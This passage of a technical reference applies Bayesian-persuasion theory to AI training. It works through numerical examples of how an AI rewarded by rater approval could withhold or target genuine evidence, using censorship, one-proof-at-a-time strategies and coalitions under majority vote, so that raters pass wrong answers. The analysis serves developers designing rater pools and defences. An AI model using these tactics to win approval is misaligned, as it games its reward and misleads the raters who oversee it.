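Now suppose that 10% of the raters are lenient, 80% are middle and 10% are sceptical. Evidence that convinces everyone still yields a mean approval of 0.5. Evidence fitted to the middle rater can accompany 2/3 of the answers, and 90% of raters approve those, so mean approval is 0.6. The AI therefore ignores the sceptical raters, who reject everything, because making the evidence strong enough to convince them would lose more approval than their rejections do.

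| Pool (lenient / middle / sceptical) | What the AI knows | Mean approval | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100% / 0 | the shares | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| a third each | the shares | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| a third each | each rater's type | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | the shares | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | each rater's type | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | the shares | 0.60 | 0.60 |

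If s is the share of sceptical raters, the AI's average approval is (2/3)(1 − s) when it aims at the middle rater and 1/2 when it aims at the sceptical one. These are equal when s is 1/4. With 24% sceptical raters and an equal number of lenient ones, the AI aims at the middle rater and the pool approves 38% of the wrong answers. With 26% of each, it aims at the sceptical rater and the pool approves 25%. A small change in recruitment can therefore have a large effect when s is near 1/4, but has little effect otherwise.

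In the last row of the table, the AI does best by providing no evidence. Only the 60% of raters who need none approve, and the pool approves more wrong answers than a uniform pool of middle raters would. Diversity thus reduces the approval of wrong answers when the AI cannot identify the rater and demanding raters are common enough to be worth convincing. When the pool varies mostly in the lenient direction, the AI has a reason to provide no evidence.

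An AI may not know the share of each type of rater. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* studies a sender who knows only the average and range of the cutoffs and wants the best guaranteed result. Suppose the AI knows that the cutoffs average 1/2 and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. It can get an average approval of 1/2 from any such pool by giving evidence strong enough to convince the sceptical rater. It can't guarantee more, because the pool could be half lenient and half sceptical, which also gives an average cutoff of 1/2, and no policy gets more than 1/2 from that pool. A cautious AI would therefore give everyone the stronger evidence, even if few raters turned out to be sceptical.

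### Letting raters choose their evidence

A developer could let raters choose the kind of support they see, such as full sources or a short summary. Their choices would tell the AI something about their types, which might seem to move the AI from 1/2 toward 13/18. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) describes such a scheme. The sender publishes a menu with one evidence policy for each type, and the receiver reports a type. The sender learns the state only after this report, then sends a message under the policy for the reported type. The scheme works as intended only if no type gains by posing as another, a condition called incentive compatibility.

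Suppose the AI offers the three policies it would use if it knew the raters' types. A rater with cutoff r gets 1 − r from approving a correct answer and −r from approving a wrong one. If the lenient rater reports her type truthfully, she sees no evidence, approves everything and gets an average payoff of 0 per answer. If she claims to be sceptical, she approves 150 answers, two thirds of them correct, and her average payoff is 1/6. The middle rater also gets 0 from her own policy, and 1/12 from the sceptical rater's. All three types therefore pick the sceptical rater's policy, and mean approval is back at 1/2.

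A more elaborate menu would not help either. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) proved in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* that, when the receiver has two actions and payoffs are linear in the state, a sender can achieve as much with one policy for everyone as with a menu of policies based on receivers' reported types.

The proof uses the payoff of each type of rater. Suppose that under some policy a rater approves a share q of all answers, and the correct answers she approves make up a share c of all answers. Her payoff is then c − qr, a straight line in her cutoff r with slope −q. If she picks her favourite policy from a menu, her payoff U(r) is the maximum of several such lines, so it is convex. In the standard pool, U(r) is at least the larger of 1/3 − r and 0, her payoff without evidence, and at most (1/3)(1 − r), her payoff from the full truth.

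Kolotilin and colleagues then show that every convex curve between these two bounds comes from some single policy. The curve's slope determines the policy, because 1 plus the slope at r is the probability that the posterior is r or lower. The upper bound ensures that these posteriors are no more spread out than full disclosure would make them, so by a 1953 theorem of David Blackwell, some evidence produces them. Each type's approval rate is minus the slope of the curve at her cutoff, so the menu and the single policy get the same approval rate from every type. For the best shared policy in the standard pool, the curve falls from 1/3 at r = 0 to 0 at r = 2/3. Its slope on that stretch is −1/2, so all three raters approve half the answers.

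When answers are either correct or wrong, the result doesn't require linear payoffs. The published *Supplement to "Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver"* (2017) proves that with two states, every incentive-compatible menu is equivalent to a single policy. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) extends the equivalence to receivers who must spend effort to take in the evidence, as a hurried rater does.

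The theorem covers only what raters knowingly tell the AI. An AI that could infer a rater's type from her earlier messages wouldn't need her to report it, and could reach 13/18. Raters have good reason to keep their type to themselves, because a lenient rater who admits she is lenient stops receiving evidence.

### Exposing bad answers and blurring good ones

Kolotilin and colleagues also describe the best policy when quality varies by degree, as it often does. Let an answer's quality ω be a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of its claims that are accurate, and let a rater with cutoff r approve when the expected quality is at least r. If a message leads raters to expect quality m, mean approval is G(m), the share of raters with cutoffs at or below m.

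The shape of G determines how much the AI reveals. Suppose the AI could split one message into two, one implying slightly higher quality than the original and the other slightly lower. If more raters have cutoffs just above the original value than just below it, the split gains more approvals than it loses. If more have cutoffs just below it, the AI does better to keep the single message. When cutoffs cluster around a middle value, the AI therefore reveals the quality of every answer below some threshold and gives all the others the same endorsement, a policy called upper censorship.

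Kolotilin and colleagues show that upper censorship is optimal for every distribution of quality, and for any fixed weight the sender puts on the receiver's own payoff, if and only if the density of the receivers' cutoffs is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never bends upward. Uniform and bell-shaped densities meet this condition. The density for a pool with two separate camps does not, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that upper censorship is best for such a pool.

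For example, suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the density of raters' cutoffs rises linearly from 0 to a peak at 1/2, then falls linearly to 0 at 1. By direct calculation, the best threshold is about 0.23. The AI gives the same endorsement to the 77% of answers above it. Their average quality is 0.61, and 70% of raters approve at that level. Adding the few approvals that weaker answers get from the most lenient raters brings mean approval to 55%, compared with 50% under either full disclosure or silence. If every rater had a cutoff of exactly 1/2, the AI would win every approval by staying silent, because the average answer would just meet the standard, so variety in the pool reduces its approvals by nearly half.

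If the raters' cutoffs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the AI gains nothing by selecting evidence. In that case G(m) = m, so mean approval equals the average quality of the answers under every evidence policy. A large pool of yes-or-no raters then behaves like one rater who reports her posterior as a score. To use this as a defence, a developer would need equal numbers of raters at every standard of proof, including some who approve almost anything and some who approve almost nothing.

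Kolotilin and colleagues apply their result to a government that decides which news outlets may publish. Each outlet endorses the government when the state of affairs exceeds the outlet's bar, and readers see every permitted outlet. If the readers' cutoffs have a log-concave density, the government's best policy is to ban every outlet whose bar is above some threshold. An AI could do much the same by reporting the results of easy checks and leaving out the hard ones. It might report that the links work, which is a low bar, but not whether an expert confirmed every claim, which would separate excellent answers from adequate ones. Kolotilin and colleagues also find that when every reader's cutoff rises by the same amount, the threshold rises too, so the government reveals more.

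### Why a rating scale changes the result

The equivalence between menus and a single policy fails when receivers have more than two actions. A numerical version of the example in the supplement shows why. Raters grade answers as poor, acceptable or excellent, and the AI is rewarded only for "excellent". Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half the raters are generous and call an answer acceptable if its expected quality is at least 0.4 and excellent if it is at least 0.7. The other half are strict, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.8.

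With one policy for everyone, the AI does best by giving the same top message to every answer with quality above 0.6. These answers average 0.8, so both groups grade them excellent, and the AI earns its reward on 40% of answers.

Now the AI offers a menu of two policies. The strict raters' policy keeps the top message for answers above 0.6 and adds a separate message for those between 0.56 and 0.6. The generous raters' policy uses the top message for everything above 0.56 and another message for answers between 0.4 and 0.5. The inflated top message lowers the generous raters' average payoff by 0.0048 per answer, but the other message raises it by 0.005 because it tells them which of the weaker answers are good enough to call acceptable, so they choose this policy. The strict raters are indifferent between the two policies, because they would grade answers with the inflated message only as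 acceptable, and they choose their own. The AI now gets "excellent" on 44% of answers from generous raters and 40% from strict ones, an average of 42%.

The menu works because generous raters care about two dividing lines, and the AI can give more precise information about one in exchange for less precise information about the other. A rater who only approves or rejects has one line, so the AI has nothing to trade. The gain here is only two percentage points, but the example shows that the theorem doesn't extend to graded scales such as HelpSteer3's. The supplement also shows that the equivalence can fail with two actions if there are three or more states and the receiver's payoff isn't linear in them.

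### Pairwise labels and the Borda count

Most reward models learn from comparisons, so developers usually don't average approvals directly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed what happens when people with different preferences supply these comparisons and the reward model has no information about who supplied which. They call any such unobserved influence on the labels hidden context. Their remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to predict a spread of scores for each answer.

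They proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short derivation. Let r(y) be the score of answer y, and let σ(r(y) − r(z)) be the probability that y beats z under the Bradley–Terry rule. Assume that the developer has unlimited comparisons and that the model can give each answer any score. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) cannot improve the predictions. Setting the derivative of the fitting error to zero gives

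average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of the actual share who prefer y to z

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. With the rivals' scores fixed, the left-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher learned score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Zermelo.

The answer with the best Borda score does not always have the highest average value to the raters. The table below applies the numbers from Siththaranjan and colleagues' example to ten raters and three ways of supporting the same answer.

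| Raters | Full derivation | Citation | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Three raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| One rater | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

An option's Borda score is its average share of wins against each option, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. For the citation this is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. The citation scores higher than the derivation, even though the derivation has more than twice its mean value and six out of ten raters prefer the derivation. Fitting the Bradley–Terry rule to these preferences gives about 1.17 for the citation, 1.03 for the derivation and 0 for no support. The fitted model predicts that 46% of raters will prefer the derivation to the citation, but 60% do.

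The explanation is that an answer's Borda score equals the average, over raters, of its percentile rank in each rater's ordering, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. A rater who finds the derivation ten points better than the alternatives can only rank it first, so the score doesn't reflect how strongly she prefers it. They describe a college-admissions chatbot trained on feedback from students, most of whom are well-off and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, although including the information matters far more to the few who need it than leaving it out matters to the rest.

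The rankings by Borda count and by mean value agree when the variation between raters follows the same distribution for every answer and is independent across answers. Otherwise, no method that uses only comparisons is guaranteed to recover the mean. Suppose half the raters value an answer at 3 and half at −1, and everyone values the other answer at 0. The first answer has a mean value of 1 and wins half its comparisons. If the values were 1 and −3, the mean would be −1, but the answer would still win half. Siththaranjan and colleagues also simulated comparisons in which some options were worth a lot to half the population and nothing to the other half. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the mean values, as the theorem predicts.

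### Evidence that has to beat a rival

Comparisons change the standard the AI's evidence must meet. Suppose a rater sees two answers, considers each equally likely to be correct before she looks at the evidence, and cares only about correctness. She prefers the answer whose evidence has the higher likelihood ratio, whatever her prior. The lenient, middle and sceptical raters therefore all make the same choice, and the rival's evidence sets the standard instead of the sceptical rater. For the AI, facing a randomly drawn rival is like facing a randomly drawn rater, with the rival's posterior in place of the rater's cutoff.

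Comparisons can give much worse or somewhat better results than approvals, as three original calculations show. All three assume a base rate of 1/3 and settle ties by a coin toss. If the rival offers no evidence, the AI can back every correct answer and 99% of the wrong ones. This evidence is almost worthless but still better than none, so the AI wins 99% of the comparisons. If the rival instead uses the policy fitted to the middle rater, the AI can win about 72% by backing slightly fewer wrong answers than the rival does, so this competition pushes it toward better evidence. But a rival that always reveals the truth loses two comparisons in three to an AI that shows nothing, because it reveals that two thirds of its own answers are wrong. Although the rater chooses sensibly each time, training on these labels still discourages the system from admitting mistakes.

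When the two answers contradict each other, raters may favor different ones before seeing any evidence. They then need different amounts of evidence to change their minds, and the earlier calculations for hidden types apply.

When raters disagree about which kind of evidence is more convincing, as the ten raters do, an AI rewarded by Borda count does better with evidence that most people find acceptable than with evidence that some find decisive and others useless. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and note the classic criticism that it rewards bland answers. Groups that respond to tailored evidence count in proportion to their size, so the AI can gain from persuading a minority even if it never wins over a majority.

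The scores also depend on which rival answers the developer includes. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people out of five rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven individual comparisons and blue wins six, so red has the higher Borda score. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two. A language model usually writes the rival answers, and Halpern and colleagues point out that many of them may be near-copies of one another. Adding such copies can change the learned scores even if no rater changes her mind.

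Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict and then fit the scores to these verdicts. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. The derivation beats both alternatives by six votes to four, so it ranks first under this rule, and the AI has no incentive to appeal to the four raters who find it worthless.

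## Majority voting and evidence aimed at a winning coalition

A developer who labels each answer by majority vote changes which rater the AI has to convince. Suppose a fixed panel of one lenient, one middle and one sceptical rater from the standard pool judges every answer. An answer passes if at least two raters approve it. As before, 100 of every 300 answers are correct, and all three raters see the same evidence.

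The AI needs to persuade only the middle rater, because any public signal that persuades her also persuades the lenient rater. It can therefore use the policy that would be best if the middle rater were the only one, so two thirds of the answers pass, including half the wrong ones. No other policy does better, because no message can win a majority without her vote.

| How the developer uses the votes | Strictest rater convinced | Approval | Wrong answers approved |
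|---|---|---|---|
| Averages them | Sceptical | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Takes the majority | Middle | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The sceptical rater votes against all 200 answers that pass, but the majority outvotes her. The AI would show the same evidence if her prior were 1/100 instead of 1/5. Her rejections reduce the AI's reward under averaging but not under majority rule, so this panel approves as many wrong answers as three middle raters would.

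With two states, the raters can be ranked from easiest to hardest to convince. If approval takes k votes, the AI has to persuade the kth rater and can ignore everyone ranked after her. But an answer can be wrong in more than one way, and raters may worry about different errors. The AI can then win over different voters on different answers.

### Three voters who all lose

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, study a politician who wants a proposal to pass, which requires the support of at least k of n voters. Before the vote, she designs a test of the proposal, and everyone sees the result. The voters share a prior but differ in what they gain or lose from the proposal in each state of the world. Since different priors can be rewritten as different gains and losses, the results also cover raters with different priors.

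In their Example 1, three states are equally likely and two votes out of three carry the proposal. Rejection gives everyone 0, and approval gives these payoffs:

| Voter | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

Without a test, each voter expects to lose 0.3, so all three reject. A test that revealed the state would not help the politician either, because two voters would always learn that they would lose.

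She can nevertheless win every time with a test that rules out one of the two false states, chosen with equal probability. If it reports "not c", voters A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, an average gain of 0.05, so they vote yes and outvote C. After "not b", A and C form the majority, and after "not a", B and C do.

Each voter is in the majority two times out of three, gaining 0.05 on average, and is outvoted the third time, losing 1. The average payoff is −0.3, so all three would be better off if the politician had never run the test. This strategy doesn't depend on the extra 0.1 in the winner's payoff. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in a paper also called *Persuading Voters*, show that victory can be certain with payoffs of exactly +1 and −1. Their voters also slightly dislike the rival candidate.

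### The beliefs that win the vote

Alonso and Câmara explain the result with what they call the win set, the set of beliefs at which at least k voters approve. With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. A single voter approves at beliefs on one side of a straight line across the triangle. Her approval set is therefore convex, meaning that if she approves at two beliefs, she also approves at every mixture of them.

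The win set need not be convex, because different voters may supply the votes in different parts of it. In Example 1, it contains the three beliefs that put half their weight on each of two states. Their average puts a third on each state, and everyone rejects at that belief. But if voters start at that average belief, the sender can design evidence that always moves them to one of the three winning beliefs. She can do the same from any mixture of winning beliefs, so her effective target is the convex hull of the win set, which is the win set with all such mixtures added.

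If the prior lies outside the hull, an optimal policy has two steps. Alonso and Câmara call the first collective persuasion. It either moves the voters to a belief in the hull or reveals that the case is hopeless, in the sense that enough voters to block the proposal are certain it is bad for them. Write d⁺ for the distance from the prior to the belief in the hull and d⁻ for the distance to the hopeless belief, with all three on one line. The chance of approval is then

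d⁻/(d⁻ + d⁺)

because posteriors must average to the prior, so the nearer belief has to come up more often. The sender picks the line that makes this fraction largest. In the second step, targeted persuasion, she splits the belief in the hull into winning beliefs, each of which satisfies a different winning coalition. Example 1 starts inside the hull and needs only this second step.

### Harm among voters who would agree if they knew the truth

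Unlike raters who all want correct answers, the voters in Example 1 have opposed interests. Example 2 removes this conflict. Its voters all rank the three states in the same order, and all would approve in the best state and reject in the other two. Alonso and Câmara present the example as a diagram, and this report adds the numbers below to illustrate it.

An answer is sound, has a minor error or has a serious one. Two approvals out of three are enough.

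| | Sound | Minor error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's payoff from approval | +2 | −3 | −4 |
| B's payoff from approval | +2 | −1 | −8 |
| C's payoff from approval | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Answers, out of 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Shown "no serious error" | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Shown "no minor error" | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Exposed as seriously wrong | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Without evidence, all three raters reject. B and C break even on the 30 answers that come with "no serious error" and approve them, while A rejects them. A breaks even on the 45 answers that come with "no minor error" and C gains from approving them, so both approve, while B rejects them. In total, 75 answers pass. A policy with only one approving message could convince B and C to pass at most 67.5 answers on average.

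The collective step separates these 75 answers from the 25 that the AI exposes. All three voters agree that belonging to the 75 is good news about an answer, but A would still lose 0.53 per answer by approving all of them, and B would lose 0.80. In the targeted step, the AI uses a disagreement between A and B to split the 75 into two groups. A considers it good news that an answer is in the "no minor error" group rather than the other, and B considers it bad news.

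When voters rank the states in the same order, the outcome is the same as if the sender faced a single voter, whom Alonso and Câmara call the weak representative voter. Here her payoffs are +2, −1 and −4, which combine B's tolerance of minor errors with A's tolerance of serious ones. The 40 sound answers give her 80 points of benefit. The AI offsets 20 of those points by passing all 20 minor errors, which harm her least, and the other 60 by passing 15 serious errors.

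Over the 100 answers, A loses 40 points and B loses 60, while C gains 30. If the panel had seen no evidence and rejected everything, each would have scored 0.

### Who gains from the evidence

Corollary 1 of *Persuading Voters* compares the voters' payoffs under the sender's best policy with their payoffs when they vote on the prior alone. When approval needs k of n votes and k < n, at most k − 1 voters end up strictly better off. The others are strictly worse off if the sender cannot reach her best result with one approving and one rejecting message, because she must then be targeting different coalitions. Only a rule that requires every vote guarantees that no voter ends up worse off.

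If k voters strictly gained, the sender would be giving them better evidence than she needs to. She could let through a few more bad proposals, keep those k voters willing to approve, and win more often.

For a panel of three under majority rule, this means that at most one rater can gain. In the two-state panel, for example, with each rater's payoffs measured in the rescaled stakes, the lenient rater gains from the approvals, the middle rater is exactly as well off as without evidence, and the sceptical rater loses.

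Someone who decides alone can't lose in this way, because she can always ignore the evidence and follow her prior. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study such a person, who wants to guess a string of bits correctly while an AI that knows the string tries to get her to guess 1 as often as possible. They prove that under any policy that is best for the AI, her payoff is at most one and a half times what her prior alone would give her, so she may learn little from the AI. A panel member can lose even if she ignores the evidence, because the others can outvote her.

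### True evidence that passes every wrong answer

The same mechanism works on raters who care only about correctness and differ only in their priors. In an example original to this reference, 40% of answers about a document are correct, 30% misquote their source (X) and 30% cite an outdated source (Y). No answer has both errors. Rater A suspects misquotation, B suspects outdated sources, and C is somewhat too trusting. Each approves an answer when she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be correct, and an answer passes with two approvals.

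An answer may misquote its source (X), rely on an outdated source (Y), or be correct. For each answer, the AI proves either that the quotation matches its source, which rules out X, or that the source is current, which rules out Y. When the answer misquotes, the AI proves that the source is current, and when the source is outdated, it proves that the quotation matches. When the answer is correct, it picks one of the two proofs by a coin toss. Every proof is genuine, and the raters know how the AI chooses.

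| | Prior: correct | Prior: X | Prior: Y | Posterior after "the quotation matches" | Posterior after "the source is current" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Rater B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Rater C | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Someone who knows the base rates | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The posteriors come from Bayes' rule. "The quotation matches" appears with half the correct answers, all the outdated ones and none of the misquoted ones. A's posterior is therefore (0.40 × 1/2)/(0.40 × 1/2 + 0.10 × 1) = 0.20/0.30 = 2/3. B's is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.50) = 2/7, and C's is 0.275/(0.275 + 0.225) = 0.55. The other proof gives the same numbers with A and B swapped.

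A and C therefore approve every answer with a matching quotation, and B and C approve every answer with a current source. Every answer passes, including the wrong ones. Without evidence, only C would have approved, and the panel would have rejected every answer.

As the last row of the table shows, both proofs have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for someone who knows how often each error occurs, so the probability that the answer is correct stays at 40%. A proof that rules out the error rater A considers most common has a likelihood ratio of 3 for her. The raters still share a common understanding of the evidence in Alonso and Câmara's sense, and they disagree only about how likely each kind of answer is.

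The result also does not depend on raters understanding the AI's policy. If they believed that the AI provided a matching quotation whenever it could, A's posterior would be 0.80, C's 0.71 and B's 0.44, and all three would still vote the same way.

An AI that earned the average of the three votes would behave differently:

| Evidence policy | Answers that pass by majority | Mean approval | Wrong answers that pass |
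|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Full truth | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One proof at a time | 1 | 2/3 | all |
| One general endorsement | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2/3 |

The AI gives the general endorsement with every correct answer and with two thirds of each kind of wrong answer, so the endorsement doesn't distinguish one kind of error from another. It raises A's and B's belief that the answer is correct to exactly 1/2 and C's to 0.65, so all three approve.

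No policy achieves a mean approval above 0.8. Let v be the probability that an answer is correct, as judged by someone who knows the base rates and has seen the AI's message. The message can persuade all three raters only if v is at least 1/2, two of them only if v is at least 0.35, and one only if v is at least 1/4. In every case, the share of raters who approve is at most 2v, and v averages 0.4, which gives the limit of 0.8. The approval rate can be higher under majority rule because two votes count as much as three.

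The example works only if C is too trusting. If C's prior matched the base rates, she would reject after either proof, and any winning message would need a v of at least 1/2. The AI could then pass at most 80% of answers, which the general endorsement would already achieve.

With a third kind of error, no rater has to be lenient. Suppose 40% of answers are correct and 20% have each of three errors. Each of three raters suspects a different error. She starts at 0.40 for "correct", 0.50 for the error she suspects, and 0.05 for each of the other two. The AI always rules out two errors. If the answer has an error, the AI leaves that one open, and if the answer is correct, it leaves each of the three open equally often. The two raters whose suspected errors are ruled out reach 0.133/(0.133 + 0.05) = 0.73 and approve. Every answer again passes by majority vote, although no rater would have approved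 any without evidence.

### Knowing the panel

Alonso and Câmara assume that the politician knows each voter's payoffs. An AI that aims at coalitions needs similar knowledge, and mistakes can greatly lower its pass rate. In the example with two errors, C approves at a posterior of 0.55. If her standard of proof were 0.60 instead of 0.50, she would reject every answer, each would get only one vote, and the pass rate would fall from 100% to zero. The general endorsement would still have an 80% pass rate, because A and B would approve it without her. An AI unsure of C's standard might well prefer the endorsement.

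The outcome also depends on which raters are on the panel together. If a second rater like A replaced B, proof that the source is current would win only C's vote, and half the answers would fail. When a developer draws a new panel for every answer, the AI can't be sure which suspicions it has to dispel.

However, the AI doesn't need a description of each rater. If the same kinds of people judge thousands of answers, training reinforces whichever pattern of proofs wins the vote.

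Disagreement can also leave the AI with no winning coalition it can persuade with public evidence. Castiglioni and Gatti (2020), in *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections*, give an example with seven voters and three equally likely states. One voter supports the sender's candidate in every state. The other six form three pairs, and each pair gains 1/2 if its own state is true and loses 1 otherwise. The sender needs four votes, so she must win over at least two pairs. But a pair votes for her candidate only if it assigns its own state a probability of at least 2/3, and no belief can assign 2/3 to two states at once. She therefore loses whatever she announces in public, although she could win every time by sending each voter a separate message.

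Voters here need to be surer than those in Example 1. There, a voter approves at a probability of about 0.48 for her own state, so one belief can satisfy two voters. Raters with conflicting suspicions and high standards of proof are therefore harder to play off against one another than raters who approve at even odds.

### Voting sincerely

The calculations assume that raters vote sincerely, whereas a strategic voter would also consider when her vote would decide the outcome. In *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020), a government asks a committee of three to ban cars on certain days. Each member has the same prior and standard of proof as Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, so the government's best public study wins approval 60% of the time. The members all see the same study and vote the same way, and none could do better by voting differently.

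Sincere voting is also a reasonable assumption for a varied panel that sees public evidence. Alonso and Câmara note that their voters have no private information, so a voter learns nothing from the fact that her vote is decisive. With only two options, she therefore can't do worse by voting for the one she prefers. Sending voters separate messages undermines this argument, because a voter whose vote is decisive can then infer something about what the others have seen.

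A different problem arises when a single vote can't change the outcome. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2024), in *Persuading sincere and strategic voters*, the published version of that work, point out that in the sender's best equilibrium with private messages, everyone approves whatever message they receive. If the others always approve, one member's rejection has no effect, so she has no reason to reject. The paper sets this equilibrium aside as unappealing. But it would be more attractive if members' pay or continued employment depended on agreeing with colleagues, since a dissenter would then be penalized without changing the outcome.

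Agreement checks would also select the wrong raters in the example with two errors. A and B each agree with the panel's verdict half the time, and C always agrees. A developer who dismissed raters below 75% agreement would remove A and B, who each notice that something is missing from half of the answers, and keep C, who approves everything. The replacements might be better, but the check would favor people like C among them too.

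### Evidence that comes in pieces

The AI in the example gains by giving one proof and leaving out the other. If every answer had to report the results of both checks, the raters would know which answers were correct and only 40% would pass. So the strategy works only if the AI can give evidence about one error without giving evidence about the other, and the raters accept answers with that evidence missing.

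A rater could instead treat a missing check as a failed one. If she did, a correct answer would need both proofs, the AI would supply both, and a single proof would show that the answer was wrong. Economists call this unravelling. The one-proof policy works on the raters in the example because they accept that correct answers also come with one proof. The AI has no reason to depart from the policy, since a correct answer passes with one proof or two, so unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender, it doesn't have to commit to the policy in advance. Titova's *Targeted Advertising in Elections* reaches a similar conclusion about a political challenger, who can win over voters with opposed preferences by revealing different verifiable information to each, without committing to anything beforehand.

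Real answers have many checkable features and raters have limited time, so answers normally report only some checks. If an AI confirms its quotations but doesn't mention the date of its source, the answer looks like ordinary work. A rater could hold the omission against the AI only if she knew which checks it could have reported.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that the AI never makes anything up. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training a persuader only on outcomes rewards misaligned shortcuts and can weaken its ability to detect fabricated claims. Even perfect fact-checking would not reveal the problem in the example, because none of the evidence is fabricated. A developer could detect it by checking a sample of answers against the truth. Answers with a proof that the quotation matches are correct 40% of the time, the same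 as the rest.

### Whether the problem is too hard for the AI

Finding the best public signal for a large electorate is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016) showed that it is also NP-hard to come within any constant factor of the sender's best result, even when she cares only about the average share of receivers who approve.

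Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti's 2019 paper proves a stronger result for k-vote rules. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee the sender any fixed share of the best achievable chance of winning, even with two candidates. The proof starts from the hard problem of deciding whether some k sets in a collection have at least q elements in common. Each element becomes a state of the world. Some voters approve only if a message gives their own element a probability of at least 1/q, and others refuse if it leaves any appreciable probability outside their own set. A message wins only if it spreads belief evenly over q elements that k of the sets share, so the sender must solve the original problem to know whether any message can win.

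The problem remains hard even when it is relaxed slightly. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, let voters follow a recommendation that is a little worse for them than the alternative, and let the sender accept an approximately optimal result. Under a standard conjecture about computing time, the time needed still grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. They also give a method that nearly matches this limit. Earlier work they cite had shown that the problem becomes tractable if the sender can also make do with slightly fewer votes.

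This offers little protection to a small panel, because the results concern cases in which the numbers of voters and states both grow. According to *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, an ordinary linear program finds the best policy when there are few receivers. Each message can be treated as a public list of who should approve, so three raters allow eight messages. With three states, the program has 24 unknowns, one for the probability of each message in each state. Five raters, the most that HelpSteer3 used for one sample, allow 32 messages.

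The problem is also manageable with many raters if there are few states. Each rater's standard divides the possible beliefs in two, and with n raters and d states, these divisions create on the order of nᵈ regions. Every belief in a region produces the same votes, so the sender has to consider only one message per region, provided that no raters' payoffs line up by coincidence. In the two-state panel, the three cutoffs leave four possible outcomes: nobody approves, only the lenient rater does, the lenient and middle raters do, or all three do.

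An AI in training doesn't have to find the best policy either, because any policy that wins more votes than showing nothing is an improvement for it. In the example with two errors, each proof is one a careful assistant might give, and training would only have to reward the habit of giving one at a time. The hardness results might slow down an AI that faced thousands of raters with dozens of distinct worries, but they rule out only a guarantee of near-optimal results in every case.

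## Whether more raters cancel out selected evidence

A developer worried about selected evidence might hire more raters for each answer, hoping that their mistakes will cancel. The mathematical case for this goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these premises, the chance that a majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes) and approaches certainty.

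Adding raters can improve accuracy quickly. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three raters is right 78% of the time, a vote of five 84%, and a vote of eleven 92%. But if each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. With raters who are right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time and a vote of eleven 25%.

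A majority vote can help even when some raters are more accurate than others. *More, better or different?* (2024) recounts a result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding on juries with a given average accuracy. Three independent jurors who average 70% accuracy do best if two of them are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, because the two accurate jurors always form a correct majority.

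### Why shared evidence breaks independence

Raters who never see each other's votes can still make the same mistakes, because they see the same evidence. In the single-rater example, the AI backs half the wrong answers with convincing evidence, and a rater with a prior of 1/3 approves all of that half. A hundred more raters with the same prior would approve the same answers.

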